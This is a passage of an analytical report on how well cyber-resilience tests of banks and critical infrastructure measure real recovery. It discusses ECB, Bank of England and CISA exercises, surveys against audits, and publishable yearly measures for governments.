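Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reports the ECB's conclusion that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them, starting with how they would keep their business running after a hack. The ECB also told banks that they should be able to meet their own recovery objectives and properly assess their dependence on outside technology companies.

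The ECB's announcement does not give the number of successful recovery tests or how long they took. Even 28 successes would have left some doubt about the other banks. If five of the 109 could not recover, a random sample of 28 would miss all five about 22 percent of the time. The ECB instead chose its sample to include a range of countries and business models.

British authorities use several kinds of test. The Bank of England's 2022 exercise used a hypothetical scenario in which payment data was corrupted. In SIMEX, a simulation held about every two years, firms and authorities practice coordinating in a crisis. In CBEST, authorized attackers target firms' live systems. CBEST is the most realistic of the three, but it mainly tests whether a firm can stop or detect an intruder. None of these tests requires a bank to rebuild its core systems while customers are waiting to use them.

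### CISA's red team and isolation pilots

CISA's red-team exercise, in which one organization's staff reacted within minutes and the other's never did, has similar limits. The organization that reacted was the water operator, according to Starks (2026) in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. After its staff shut the red team out, the team asked insiders for the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. It then reached a computer in the buffer zone between the office and control networks before staff detected the team again and isolated the machine.

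The exercise is good evidence that the staff can detect an intruder near the control network, but it did not test whether they could supply water with that network switched off. The operator had also asked for the test, and utilities that volunteer are probably better prepared than others.

CISA's pilot assessments under CI Fortify examine whether an operator can keep delivering its service in isolation. In May 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen declined to name the first participants, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. CISA does not appear to have published any results since.

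Geller (2026) reports in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that CISA has stopped offering six other free assessments because of concerns about workload. One examined how an operator manages its dependence on outside suppliers, and others covered ransomware readiness and incident handling. CISA said it wanted to reduce redundancy and would point operators to its voluntary performance goals instead, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*. An operator that checks itself against a list of goals may miss a dependency that an experienced outsider would have asked about.

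| Exercise or test | What participants did | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE tabletop, 2024 | Discussed a long conflict | Whether backup equipment and staffing plans work |
| GridEx, 2025 | Used their emergency plans in a simulated attack | Restoring real substations |
| Locked Shields, 2026 | Defended real controllers in a simulated grid | The participants' own plants |
| CISA red team, 2026 report | Faced authorized attackers on their own networks | Supplying the service without those networks |
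| ECB test, 81 banks | Described their plans and sent documents | Whether the plans work |
| ECB test, 28 banks | Attempted to restore IT systems | Weeks of business without those systems |

### What operators believe and what auditors find

Surveys cover far more organizations than exercises can, but they record opinions. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 31 percent of respondents had little confidence in their country's ability to respond to major cyber incidents, up from 26 percent a year earlier. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84 percent were confident that their country could protect critical infrastructure, compared with 13 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean.

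The sixfold gap between the regions is in confidence, and it doesn't show that infrastructure in the first region is six times as safe. Respondents may know little about their country's power plants, and people who recently lived through a serious attack may be less confident but better prepared. The survey also came out in January 2026, before that year's jump in AI hacking ability and the attacks on American water systems.

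Asking operators about their own plants helps only if the questions are specific. Most companies in TXOne's survey said they patched frequently even though patch coverage was low, and asking whether staff can run a plant by hand could produce a similarly misleading answer. An auditor can check the answer if the survey instead asks when staff last did so and for how many hours. Questions about backups need to be equally specific, because a company that copies its controller programs every night may never have loaded one onto a spare controller.

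Audits tend to show lower readiness than surveys. The EPA said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic requirements, in some cases because parts of their risk assessments or emergency plans were missing. The same year, the EPA's inspector general scanned 1,062 drinking water systems from the outside and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which serve about 27 million people. Outside scans can detect exposed controllers but don't test whether staff could run the pumps without them.

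After the WannaCry ransomware disrupted English hospitals in 2017, Britain's National Audit Office reported that inspectors had assessed cybersecurity at 88 of the 236 health service trusts before the attack and that none had passed. The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had not tested it locally.

By comparison, only 23 percent of public-sector organizations in the World Economic Forum's survey said their cyber resilience was insufficient. The survey and the audits cover different countries, years and standards, so the size of the gap means little. But MITRE's participants also overestimated their backup communications, which suggests that operators' confidence is a poor substitute for testing. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) likewise argues for realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists can hide problems that appear only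 in practice.

The most convincing test would be to disconnect or rebuild a plant's vital systems and measure how much service customers still get. A mistake during the test could cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent, which is another reason to start small.

### Measures a government could publish

A government could publish a few results from such tests every year. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has already told its staff what senior officials need to know about national preparedness. The measures in the table would give the public similar information.

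| Yearly measure | How to obtain it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in isolation with service above the minimum | Disconnect the vital systems and time the test | A three-day test misses a certificate that expires in week five |
| Hours to rebuild | Load offline copies onto spare equipment and wait until it runs the process | One controller is much easier than forty |
| Share of normal service delivered by hand | Switch off automation for a shift and measure output | The operator may schedule its best crew |
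| Share of critical customers supplied | Check each one during the isolation test | The operator may list only customers it can easily serve |
| Share of failed tests since put right | Repeat the test | Operators may fix the tested site and neglect the others |

Tracking national progress would take far fewer visits than auditing every operator. If inspectors tested 200 randomly chosen American community water systems and 60 percent passed, the share of all such systems that would pass would probably be between 53 and 67 percent. If 75 percent of a new random sample passed the next year, the improvement would be too large to attribute to chance. Two inspectors could do this work if each made 100 visits a year.

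The sample of operators would have to be random, but CISA's assessments are voluntary. If only well-prepared utilities agreed to a test, the published figures could improve while the rest of the sector got worse. A government would therefore need the legal power to choose which operators it tests, or would at least have to publish how many refused.

Some results have to stay secret, because an attacker could use a list of utilities that failed an isolation test to find where an outage would last longest. MITRE shares its full findings only with American operators and government bodies, and the ECB gave each bank its feedback individually. But CISA's red-team report included reaction times and common mistakes without naming either organization. A government could do the same for a whole sector, and leave out any group so small that readers could guess who had failed.

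Residents would then know how water utilities were doing in general but not whether their own had passed. The utility's board and regulator should have that result, and the government could release it once the utility has fixed any problems the test found. The rules of the test can be public from the start, including how long it lasts, what inspectors disconnect and how much service a utility must maintain to pass. Otherwise, a government could improve its figures by making the test easier.
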